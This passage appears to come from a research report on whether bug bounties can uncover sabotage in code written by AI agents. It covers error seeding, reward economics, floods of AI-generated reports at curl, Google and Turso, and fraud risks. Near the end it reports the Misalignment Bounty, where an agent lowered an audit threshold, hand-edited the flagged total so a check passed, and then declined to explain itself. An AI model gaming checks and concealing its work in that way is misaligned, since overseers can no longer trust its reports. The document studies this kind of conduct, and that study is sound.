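Besides measuring hunters' skill, planted flaws can help a payer estimate how many other flaws remain in its own code, if it mixes them into that code before the hunt. Software testers call this error seeding. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch.

Suppose a company plants 10 flaws and invites hunters to search. They find 8 of the planted flaws and 4 that the company didn't plant. If hunters are equally good at finding both kinds, the 4 should also be about 80% of the total:

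*unplanted flaws = unplanted flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found) = 4 × (10 ÷ 8) = 5*

The company would conclude that about one unplanted flaw remains. Even if the assumption is right, it should treat this estimate cautiously because the numbers are so small. Hunters who find 8 out of 10 planted flaws could have a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%, which would put the total number of unplanted flaws between four and nine.

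The bigger problem is the assumption that hunters find real sabotage as often as they find planted flaws. If they find 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, then finding 4 real ones means that there were about 10, and 6 remain instead of the 1 that the formula implies. The worse hunters are at finding real sabotage, the fewer cases they report and the safer the code appears. If they find every planted flaw but none of the sabotage, the formula gives an estimate of zero.

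Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 known real bugs. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs (76%) and none of the real ones. The seeding formula would have estimated that these programs had no real bugs, when they had at least 50.

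Most of those planted bugs came from automatic tools, which tended to put them in places that a fuzzer reaches easily. Newer versions of the tools made the bugs harder to find, but they were still significantly easier to find than real ones. DARPA's handmade flaws were probably more realistic, and the systems that found them also found real flaws. Even so, the formula gives totals that are too low to believe for the two dozen projects in the final, several of which have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, which implies that the projects contained only 21 real vulnerabilities and that three were left. If the systems found 25 real flaws, as Zhang and colleagues count, the total is 29, with four left.

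The amount of sabotage is harder to estimate than the number of accidental bugs, because a saboteur can choose flaws that reviewers are likely to miss. The four unplanted flaws in the example might also all be honest mistakes, so the company would have to establish which were deliberate before it could use the formula to estimate sabotage.

The same weakness affects a search that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a codebase contains a single piece of sabotage. If hunters would find it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 0.8%. A company can use planted flaws to learn which detection rate is closer to the truth only if they are as hard to find as real sabotage. It can improve the test by asking skilled people, or another AI, to make the planted flaws as hard to find as they can. It can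 also treat the share of planted flaws that hunters find as an upper limit. If they miss half of the planted flaws, they will probably miss at least half of any real sabotage.

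## What do bug bounties yield, and who finds the flaws?

The reviewers in these tests searched because someone had hired them or because a contest was certain to pay somebody. An open bounty has to attract people who may well earn nothing. Google's records suggest that higher rewards can bring in more reports of the most valuable flaws, mostly by changing what skilled hunters work on. But those flaws turned up fairly regularly, and sabotage probably wouldn't.

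### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rewards since 2013. Wang and colleagues compared the flaws that hunters reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months after it. Their data cover 957 vulnerabilities from 487 hunters. They counted each flaw once and left out any that came from grants or special events, so the results describe the ordinary open bounty.

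Google sorts its products into tiers by how much harm an attack on them could do. The maximum reward roughly tripled for the top tier, where a flaw can have global impact, and stayed the same for the lowest. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used two other Google programmes that had kept similar reward tables since 2022, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software.

| | Flaws per month before | Flaws per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after |
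|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws in the main bounty | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Top-tier flaws only | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 |

Hunters reported about 13 more flaws a month after the raise, an increase of 37%. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but the raise may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after it, then checked whether the count jumped or began rising faster when the rewards changed. They couldn't confirm either for all flaws together. A flaw can take months to find, so any effect may have been gradual, and six months is little data.

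The count in the comparison programmes rose by only 11%, which could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that something affecting all of Google's bounties explains the 37%. But the comparison is rough, because it covers only two programmes and their average payment rose by 76% even though Google hadn't changed their payment tables.

Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with its own publicity. Wang and colleagues counted that bounty as part of the main one because it covered the same software as before. When they removed all the cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value flaws remained.

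That increase is the more convincing result. Top-tier flaws rose from about 6 in the 18 months before the raise to 20 in the six months after it, an increase of three a month. Flaws whose reports Google's reviewers considered exceptional, which they label "high merit", more than tripled from 1.5 a month. Google redrew its tiers when it raised the rewards, so some of the top-tier increase may come from sorting flaws differently. This should affect the merit label less, because it describes the report and not the product.

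### How strongly hunters responded

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, which here means

*percentage change in flaws per month ÷ percentage change in average payment*

An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number of flaws grew in proportion to the pay. For top-tier flaws, the number rose by 900% and the average payment by 124%, which gives an elasticity of 7.24. The estimate is based on only about 26 flaws, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, though even 2.2 would be a strong response.

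Hunters reported more high-severity flaws after the raise, but the number grew much less than the payments did. The elasticity was only 0.26 for these flaws and 0.21 for all flaws. Severity refers to how bad an attack is, not to the tier of the product it hits. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding most of the easy flaws they could, and had more room to shift their attention to valuable ones.

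Each extra flaw cost Google more than the average payment, because the raise also applied to flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. Google's spending, estimated as the number of flaws times the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. If the raise caused the whole increase in reported flaws, Google paid roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw and about $17,600 for each additional top-tier flaw. Nobody knows how many of these flaws Google's own engineers would have found without the bounty.

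Money could direct skilled people to targets where they had previously found a flaw about once every three months, which is encouraging for a sabotage bounty. But those targets did contain top-tier flaws. A larger reward can make people search harder, but they can't find more backdoors than the code contains. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher pay improved the work of online freelancers if they believed that more effort would produce better results. Hunters may not believe that about a search for sabotage, particularly after a few months without a payout.

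### A few people find most of the valuable flaws

Hunters who had submitted reports before Google raised its bounties found some of the extra flaws. They found more top-tier and high-merit flaws than before, but they didn't drive the increase in the overall count. The share of flaws found in Google's ordinary products fell by about half, which is consistent with hunters moving to better-paid targets.

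Newcomers also found more flaws, but the number of first-time submitters didn't grow noticeably. Instead, the raise seems to have attracted a few very productive hunters. Most newcomers never find a flaw that Google accepts, so counting sign-ups is a poor way to judge a bounty.

Google's total payments have since grown much faster than the number of people it pays. According to heise online's article *Google*, the company paid $17.1 million to 747 hunters in 2025, up 45% from $11.8 million in 2024, while the number of hunters rose 13% from 660. The top hunter earned $811,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Google (2025) reports a similar but weaker pattern in its Android and device programmes for 2024, when submissions fell by 8% but critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 2%.

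A company looking for sabotage might therefore do better to attract five excellent hunters than 500 average ones. But it may struggle to recruit them from another bounty. Only a handful of hunters moved between Google's main bounty and the comparison programmes, probably because the software was so different. Someone who is very good at breaking into web applications may be unable to find flaws in a bank's payment code.

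### Why hunters move on

A bounty also gets less attractive with age. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations, using data up to February 2016. Most bounties received a burst of valid reports within weeks of launch, after which the rate declined roughly in proportion to

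*1 / t^0.4*

where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, hunters find about 40% as many flaws in the tenth week as in the first, and about a fifth as many after a year. Some bounties didn't fit the pattern. Twitter's, for example, produced flaws at a nearly constant rate.

Later flaws paid more on average, but not enough to make up for being harder to find. Within a single bounty, the expected pay from a hunter's tenth find was about 35% of that from her first. Across all the bounties, expected pay rose slightly with each further find, so a hunter did better by moving between bounties. For each new bounty that opened in a given month, each existing one received about 1.2 fewer reports.

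Bounties with twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws, while each hunter usually found only a limited number in any one bounty. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to hunters' different skills and habits, and advise payers to keep recruiting new hunters instead of concentrating on those who have already done well. This advice is compatible with the importance of Google's few top hunters, because a payer can look for excellent people and still replace them once they run out of ideas.

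Google's experience suggests that higher rewards can revive an old bounty, at least for a while. Google raised the rewards after its main bounty had been running for 14 years. Top-tier and high-merit finds seemed to taper off in the later months of 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier flaws.

Agent-written code has an advantage here because it keeps changing. Maillart and colleagues recommend pointing hunters to major updates and temporarily raising rewards when they come out, which a company could do each time its agent finishes a large job. But hunters also need some sign that there is something to find. A sabotage bounty that paid no one in its first year would look like a waste of time, even if the code had changed completely.

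### What hunters want

Money is the most important benefit to hunters, but learning comes close. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting list and interviewed 24. They estimated from the ratings that a hunter would rank money above learning 53% of the time and above reputation 80% of the time.

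When choosing a bounty, hunters cared most about its scope, meaning the products and types of flaw it covers. A wide scope gives them more chances to find something that pays. A bounty that paid only for deliberate sabotage would have a very narrow scope, even if it covered all of a company's code. Hunters also preferred technology they already knew, and many wanted a promise that the company wouldn't take legal action against people who followed the rules.

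Bounty hunters' biggest complaints were slow replies from payers and disputes about what a flaw was worth. Sabotage would probably make both worse, because payers would need time to investigate whether a flaw was deliberate. Until then, hunters wouldn't know whether they had earned $100,000 or the price of an ordinary bug.

More than half of the hunters in the rating survey spent less than ten hours a week on bounties. Of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. Several people told Akgul and colleagues that the uncertain pay kept them from hunting full-time. Seven thought payment should reflect effort as well as results. The survey probably missed people who had tried bounties and given up, so it may understate these problems.

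A typical bug bounty participant can expect to earn little. In 2025, for example, about 420 people took part in the security company Sophos' bounty, which paid $59,400 for 52 reports, according to the company's *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. That comes to $1,142 per rewarded report but only $141 per participant. At least seven in eight participants must have earned nothing.

Sophos offered as much as $80,000 for a particular kind of attack on its Windows security product. Hunters reported seven valid flaws in that product and received $9,600 altogether. The highest payment for any Sophos product that year was $8,000. Some hunters told Akgul and colleagues that they mainly looked at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they didn't expect to find a critical one. They might ignore a large reward for finding sabotage for the same reason.

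Money can also lead hunters to sell a flaw instead of reporting it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for secret ways to break into iPhones. Brokers want only a narrow range of working attacks, so most flaws have no such buyer. A working backdoor in widely used software might attract one, and anyone offering a $100,000 bounty for reporting it would be relying partly on the hunter's conscience.

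### Would anyone search for rare sabotage?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company offers $100,000 for confirmed sabotage in one codebase. There is a 1% chance that the code contains any. If it does, a hunter has a 30% chance of finding it and, having found it, a 70% chance of being first. Assume too that the company accepts every correct report. Her expected pay is

*1% × 30% × 70% × $100,000 = $210*

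At $60 an hour, that covers three and a half hours of work. To break even on a search that takes $5,000 worth of her time, she would need the chance of sabotage to be about 24%.

More hunters would improve the company's chances of finding the sabotage but make the offer worse for each hunter. Against two equally good rivals, the hunter would have about a 70% chance of being first. Against nine, her chance would fall to 32% and her expected pay to $97. The company pays for the sabotage only once, so the hunters' combined expected pay can't exceed 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. Hunters who responded only to money would therefore do about $1,000 worth of searching in total.

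People don't respond only to money. The expected pay of $210 is more than the $141 that Sophos's average participant received in 2025, and about 420 people still took part. Some probably spent an afternoon on it, enjoyed themselves and learned something, and a sabotage bounty could attract the same casual interest. It is harder to get skilled people to spend weeks on code that is probably clean, when a hunter would still have an 81% chance of having earned nothing after 100 such searches.

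A search is more worthwhile for someone who already has a clue, as Andres Freund did with the XZ Utils backdoor. If an odd delay or a strange error raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to 25%, the same reward gives an expected payment of $5,250, slightly more than the $5,000 cost of the search. A standing reward also costs the company very little while nobody finds anything.

Planted flaws could give hunters smaller, steadier payments. The theoretical paper *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) concludes that even one planted flaw can encourage more people to search for real ones. But it finds planting particularly useful when real flaws are likely to exist, which isn't the case here.

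### Paying for the search itself

A fixed-fee audit removes the hunter's risk. If the company pays an auditor $5,000 for the same search, with the same 1% chance of sabotage and 30% chance of finding it, it would need about 333 audits, each of a different codebase, to expect one find. Those audits would cost $1.67 million in total, which is also the reward a single bounty hunter would need to break even on her search. The bounty is cheaper only if hunters work for less than their time is worth, because they enjoy it or overestimate their chances.

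A company that pays for an audit has some idea of how much searching took place. If an auditor spends 80 hours on the code and finds nothing, the company can at least roughly estimate what she might have missed. If nobody claims a bounty, the company can't tell whether 50 experts found nothing or nobody looked.

Google has also tried paying for effort. In December 2024 it offered a large grant to a small group of its top hunters, and Wang and colleagues report that this drew the hunters' attention away from the ordinary bounty. So a payer can get the best people to work on a problem it chooses, though their other work may suffer. Google also brings hunters together for short, invitation-only events, where it still pays by result. One event on its cloud products in June 2025 led to 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

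A $100,000 bonus for finding sabotage would add only $300 to the expected cost of each audit, but it would do little to discourage careless searches. If an extra week of work raised the auditor's chance of finding sabotage from 30% to 40%, her expected bonus would go up by just $100. Planted flaws would be a better check on her diligence.

Like a contest, an audit misses whatever the agent changes afterwards. Sophos values its bounty partly because it provides scrutiny all year round, unlike a one-off assessment. A company could hire auditors to do the searching that a reward can't pay for, examining its most sensitive code after each major change. It could also keep a standing reward open for everything else, including clues that turn up between audits.

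### Cheaper searches with AI

The Google study deliberately ends in 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws became popular. These tools make searching cheaper, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that generating a suspicion is only part of the cost of a valid report. The other part is checking which suspicions are right, so they calculate

*cost per valid report = (cost of generating suspicions + cost of checking them) ÷ number that prove valid*

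Suppose an AI scan of the codebase costs $10 and flags 20 suspicious places. If the hunter needs 15 minutes to check each one and values her time at $60 an hour, the search costs $310 in total, more than her expected pay of $210. If the AI can also do most of the checking, so that she needs only five minutes for each place, the total falls to $110 and the search is worth doing. Whether AI makes rare sabotage worth hunting therefore depends heavily on how well it can rule out its own false alarms.

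Companies that pay bounties can use the same tools. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model identified 271 bugs for one release of the Firefox browser. If companies find most ordinary flaws this way, hunters will have fewer small rewards to live on while they look for sabotage. SecurityWeek reports that Google has already cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser while raising its highest Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million.

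A hunter can also save the $300 by sending the payer all 20 suspicions unchecked. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in the study. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were not valid.

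## How much of what comes in is duplicate, false or gamed?

Payers were sorting through bad reports long before AI could write them, and many good reports described flaws that someone else had already found. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) puts duplicates at 30% to 40% of submissions and notes that several hunters may each spend weeks on the same flaw.

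### Why hunters rush

Paying only the first person to report a flaw stops hunters from sharing it with friends so that each can collect the reward. But it also encourages haste. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (O'Hare and Shepherd, 2020) describes a common result. One hunter submits a report without essential details, and while the payer is asking for them, a second hunter submits a thorough report of the same flaw. The second report counts as a duplicate, even though the payer may learn more from it.

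In March 2026 Bugcrowd complained that some accounts used software to claim common types of flaw as soon as a programme opened, before showing that the flaws did any harm. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne's programmes for open-source software get more duplicate reports because several hunters run AI scanners on the same public code.

Duplicates can help the payer estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two hunters search the same code independently. One finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second hunter found 40% of the first hunter's flaws. If she also found 40% of all the others, her 8 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is about 20. This is error seeding with the first hunter's finds in place of planted flaws. If both hunters use the same scanner, though, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

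Duplicates would cause an extra problem for a sabotage bounty, because a company that confirms one piece of sabotage has good reason to keep it secret while it checks the agent's other work, which could take weeks. Anyone who finds the same flaw in that time won't be paid, and may suspect the company of inventing an earlier report to avoid paying.

### What happened at curl

The best public record of a bounty in trouble comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time the bounty closed, it had paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

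From the start, most of the reports curl received were wrong. Around the end of 2023, it had received 415, of which 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 77 were otherwise useful, mostly because they described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% weren't useful, but Stenberg didn't see this as a serious problem because the team could usually reject them quickly.

AI made bad reports take longer to reject. On 28 December 2023 someone submitted a report in neat, correct English that described a flaw and proposed a fix. Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times and couldn't find the problem. He then had to question the reporter for several hours before he was sure the flaw didn't exist.

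In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports that an AI had obviously written. Most invalid reports were therefore not obvious slop, though he suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent them.

Three or four members of the security team checked each report, taking half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only one report in 20 was valid, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. At $60 an hour, that is $1,800 to $14,400, so checking cost more than the average reward even at the low end. Some of these members had only about three hours a week for curl.

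Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports came in after that, but Stenberg warned in his 12 February email, *Daniel's week*, that the drop might be a temporary effect of the move. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without a reward.

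The reports then became better and far more numerous. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reporters seemed to be using AI. Another 43% or so of the year's reports described ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026), which leaves about four in ten with nothing useful, compared with two thirds at the end of 2023.

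Stenberg (2026) later counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Not all of them came from individual volunteers, because companies that build AI scanners also send curl their findings. Anthropic's scanner supplied 25 findings in one week of December.

The team still had to check each valid report, write a patch, work out when the flaw had entered the code and publish a notice about it. By May more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest (Stenberg, *What the bliss taught us*, 2026). They feared a flood of reports when they reopened in August, but only seven came in the first week, and one of those was valid (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026).

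The relief didn't last, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions as below high severity. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but finds this acceptable because the flaws aren't terrible. A company looking for sabotage couldn't do the same, because a public report of a backdoor would show attackers where it is and alert whoever planted it.

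### Was money the cause?

Stenberg suspected that the chance of payment was a big reason for curl's bad reports. The drop in February and the return of useful reports once nobody could expect a reward both fit this. But HackerOne's figures for the year before curl stopped paying show no meaningful increase in reports at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Rewards may attract bad reports, but they don't explain why curl received so many more than those projects did.

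The timing makes the cause even harder to identify. Lee dates the surge of AI-written reports across HackerOne to February 2026, when more capable models and tools came out, but that was also the first month in which curl paid nothing. Better models could explain why the reports improved, and the move to GitHub could explain why they briefly became rarer. To separate these causes, someone would have to stop payments at a randomly chosen half of a group of similar projects and change nothing else.

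The flood of reports at curl shows that people will look for flaws without a reward if searching takes little effort and the code is public. But the project may still have lost something by ending payments. Every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years has been low or medium severity, and the project last published a high-severity one in October 2023, when it was still paying. A reward might have persuaded an expert to spend a month looking for something worse, though nobody can tell from curl's records whether it existed.

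Finding a flaw in curl also impresses other security researchers, so hunters get some benefit even when they aren't paid. A company that shows its private code to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement can't offer much public recognition, so it would probably have to pay them instead.

### Google's freeze and the platforms' figures

In March 2026, Google began to demand stronger proof for reports to its open-source bounty, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). For example, a reporter could reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. Six months later, automated submissions were still overwhelming the programme, and Google froze product reports on 1 October.

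The freeze applies only to product vulnerabilities, so the open-source bounty still covers project settings and supply-chain components, meaning the outside software that a project depends on. This is useful for finding sabotage, because the XZ Utils backdoor reached its victims through a component of this kind. Markovic reports that Google may also still accept flaws in some of the frozen code through its cloud bounty if they affect its cloud products, and that it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

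Google described the vast majority of the automated submissions as invalid. The gap between that and curl's experience in 2026 may be smaller than it seems, because about 85% of curl's reports also failed to describe a real vulnerability. Curl's reports look better mainly because Stenberg gives credit for ordinary bugs.

Computing reports that the software company Nextcloud also paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, stopped taking new submissions for the same reason, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

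HackerOne (2026) is more positive, reporting in April that submissions had grown 76% in a year while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague argues that the extra reports therefore aren't just noise.

Even if the share of valid reports stays the same, growth brings many more bad ones. For every 100 reports that HackerOne's customers received a year earlier, 25 were valid and 75 weren't. After 76% growth, the same customers would get 44 valid reports and 132 invalid ones. They would have to reject 57 more reports than before and fix the flaws described in 19 more. In its annual research report, HackerOne (2026) says that the backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing flaws faster.

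Programmes also differed widely from the platform-wide average. Lee reports that the surge affected public programmes more than private ones, and that those covering open-source code had even higher submission rates. By the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne's volume was 130% higher than a year before. Lee says the proportion of useful reports was improving but gives no figure. By then, HackerOne had also introduced several new controls that would keep out bad reports. The company sells report-sorting services and published the April figures to launch one of them.

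In three weeks of March, Bugcrowd's queues grew by more than 334%, even after it excluded legitimate reports from hunters working in the usual way. Many of the new reports had thin evidence and near-identical wording. Computing reported that most of that month's submissions were false or of low quality. So it isn't safe to assume HackerOne's steady 25% for a new bounty, particularly one that is open to everyone and offers an unusually large reward.

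### Flaws made for the reward

The database company Turso offered $1,000 for any bug that could corrupt data in its product. Bug hunters had to prove each one by extending the company's testing software, which kept the standard of submissions high for most of a year. Turso paid five people and later hired one of them. Then, as Costa explains in *The Wonders of AI*, so many AI-written submissions arrived that the maintainers spent days doing little but closing them.

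One submitter added a flaw to the source code and then reported that the program could corrupt data. Another wrote garbage into a database file by hand and presented the damage as a bug. It isn't clear whether people came up with these ideas or AI agents did after someone told them to find a bug and collect the money. Turso ended the bounty because, according to Costa, a submission might take a minute to generate and hours to read and answer.

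Turso's maintainers could tell that the submitter had added the flaw because it existed only in the submitter's copy of the code. An engineer or contractor with write access (permission to change the official copy) could attempt a far more convincing fraud by planting a flaw in the real product and having a friend report it.

A sabotage bounty would make it especially tempting to plant a flaw and then report it. In the earlier example of a $100,000 reward, an honest hunter could expect only $210. Someone who planted the flaw would already know where it was. With the same 70% chance of reporting it first, they could expect $70,000, before allowing for the risk of dismissal or prosecution.

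Even a few dishonest insiders could account for a large part of the finds. Suppose 1% of 100,000 codebases contain real sabotage, and each codebase has one honest hunter, who has a 30% chance of finding any sabotage in it. The hunters find 300 cases. If insiders plant and report flaws in one codebase in 1,000, those 100 fraudulent cases make up a quarter of all finds. If real sabotage is ten times rarer, the honest hunters find only 30 cases, and the same 100 fraudulent cases make up 77% of the total.

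A company that believed the report might spend months rechecking sound work by its coding agent, which might cost more than the reward. The project's history might not clear the agent, because an engineer can get the agent to make the harmful change. The company would need the instructions the agent received as well as the code, and even then it might struggle to prove who intended the harm.

A bounty can tempt an engineer to plant a flaw and split the reward with whoever reports it. In Build It, Break It, Fix It the builder lost whatever the breaker gained, but an employer can't fine an engineer $100,000 whenever someone finds a flaw in her code. It can bar employees from claiming rewards, but their friends could still claim them. A fixed-fee audit removes the temptation, but planting flaws to test the auditor's diligence brings some of it back, because anyone who knows where the flaws are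 could sell the list to the auditor.

People who check reports can cheat too. In 2022 HackerOne discovered that an employee who triaged reports had been stealing hunters' findings. According to The Hacker News (2022), the employee had access to customers' reports from 4 April to 23 June and anonymously sent some of the information to customers outside the platform, hoping to collect more bounties. The Stack reports that the employee contacted seven customers. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* reports that HackerOne treated the resubmitted reports as duplicates and that the original hunters kept their claims to payment.

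Duplicates are so common that a stolen report can pass for one. HackerOne discovered a theft by one of its employees only because a customer doubted that two people had found the same flaw independently. The company then identified the employee and cut off access in less than a day, so its records were good enough to trace the theft once someone checked them. A sabotage report that pays $100,000 would be much more tempting to steal than most reports that go through triage.

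Some companies submit reports more for the reviewers' verdicts than for the money. Bugcrowd says it traced a number of accounts to security firms that were sending in vague reports under several names and using the responses to train their own AI systems. In effect, Bugcrowd's staff were providing free training feedback. In a sabotage bounty this would also be dangerous, because a long series of verdicts would reveal what the payer's reviewers can and can't recognise.

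### What the remedies cost

Bounty platforms have long used hunters' records to limit bad reports. HackerOne lets a programme turn away people with too few valid reports, or restrict how many reports one person can send in a given time, as O'Hare and Shepherd describe. In 2025 Stenberg found that such penalties did little to deter newcomers, who could open another account the following week. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have since required hunters to prove their identity before submitting to paid programmes. Bugcrowd also limits how many unresolved reports an account with a poor record can have at once.

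These rules are hardest on people with no track record, whom a sabotage bounty can't easily do without. Andres Freund, who spotted the XZ Utils backdoor, and Sinan Can Demir, who spotted the malicious code from AISI's test, might not have had any standing on a bounty platform. A limit on unresolved reports is therefore better than a ban, because it still lets a stranger send in one good report. Identity checks may scare off a contractor who fears for her job, but they also make it easier to discover that a claimant lives with the engineer who wrote the flaw.

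An entry fee that the payer refunds for valid reports would discourage guesses without requiring a record. If *p* is the chance that a report is valid, *R* is the reward and *F* is the fee, a report that costs nothing to produce is worth sending when

*p × R > (1 − p) × F*

A fee of about $100 would make it pointless to submit a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100,000. The fee would hardly matter to a hunter who is 50% sure of her finding, because her expected winnings would be $50,000. But $100 is a lot of money for some students and for people in poorer countries. A hunter would also have to trust the payer not to reject good reports and keep the fees. Stenberg decided against a fee for curl, partly because international payments and refunds would create more work for the maintainers.

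Inviting only known hunters removes most of the junk. Costa came to believe that an open system can't survive alongside a financial reward, so Turso kept its project open and dropped the money. A company with private code would more naturally keep the reward and limit who can report. It would lose people like Freund and Demir, but they couldn't have seen the code anyway. O'Hare and Shepherd suggest that invitations may also lead hunters to flood public programmes with reports, to build up the record that gets them invited.

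Payers can also refuse to read a report until the hunter has proved that the flaw is real. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues that nobody should spend time on a report unless it includes a repeatable demonstration or software can check it automatically. If the payer runs the demonstration on its own official copy, tricks like the one at Turso fail immediately. Given what happened with the PyPI package, the payer should run it on an isolated machine that holds no login details.

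Demanding proof works less well for sabotage than for ordinary security holes. A hunter can prove that a password check is missing by logging in without a password. Proving that safety-test software makes a model look slightly safer than it is is much harder, because someone must first work out the right scores. Freund's first clue was a half-second delay, and a programme that insisted on proof would have turned him away until he had spent much more time investigating. A payer could keep a separate, unpaid channel for such suspicions, but would have to read every report sent to it.

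O'Hare and Shepherd propose paying other trusted hackers to check each report. This would spread the work, but the checkers could leak the flaw or approve a friend's bad report. A checker could also reject a good report and then submit it as her own, which is close to what a HackerOne employee did.

AI triage costs the least per report and is already widely used. HackerOne's agents now handle close to half of all its reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and other reports that don't qualify. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a hunter comments on an automatic rejection, a person looks at the report again. This safeguard is sensible but could be expensive. When Turso began closing suspected AI submissions automatically, bots opened complaints asking for manual review.

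Rejecting a valid report also matters more when the report is about sabotage. Suppose an AI filter rejects 5% of valid reports. If the flaw is an ordinary one, another hunter will often report it a few weeks later, so the payer loses little. But sabotage may only ever be reported once, so the payer might never learn of it. The payer could have a person read every rejected report that alleges sabotage, but hunters would soon learn to allege it in every report.

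## What have bounties for AI misbehaviour paid for?

A few newer bounties pay people to show that an AI system itself behaves badly, which makes them more like a sabotage bounty. So far they have mostly rewarded behaviour that a hunter can reproduce, and they have paid little for misbehaviour by agents.

### The Misalignment Bounty

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran its Misalignment Bounty from 5 August to 9 September 2025. It wanted clear, repeatable examples of agents pursuing goals that nobody had intended, partly to make the public more aware of the risk. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. One earned $1,000, three earned $500 each and five earned $250 each, a total of $3,750.

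Each submission contained instructions for an agent, a description of the case and an isolated software environment for the agent to work in. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model on each submission. An AI judge then searched the logs for real misbehaviour before people studied the examples and chose the winners.

Palisade had eight criteria for scenarios. A scenario had to be new, plausible, within the reach of current or near-future AI, and simple enough to explain in two or three sentences. The harm had to be real, a non-expert had to be able to understand the threat, and the misbehaviour had to arise without contrived instructions. Palisade also wanted scenarios that people would share widely. A missing password check in a payment service is the kind of flaw a sabotage bounty needs to find, but people probably wouldn't share it widely.

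One of the $500 winners comes fairly close to sabotage. The agent had to audit a list of transactions with a ready-made script, and the audit then had to pass a check by a second script. The first script reported no suspicious transactions, so the second failed the audit for flagging too few. The agent lowered the threshold for suspicious transactions from 10,000 to 1,000. It then changed the total in the report from zero to five by hand, and the audit passed.

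The audit script did have a bug that made it report zero, and the agent then fixed it. But it left the lower threshold in place, and three of the five flagged transactions were suspicious only because of that change. In follow-up questioning, the agent declined to explain how it had done the job.

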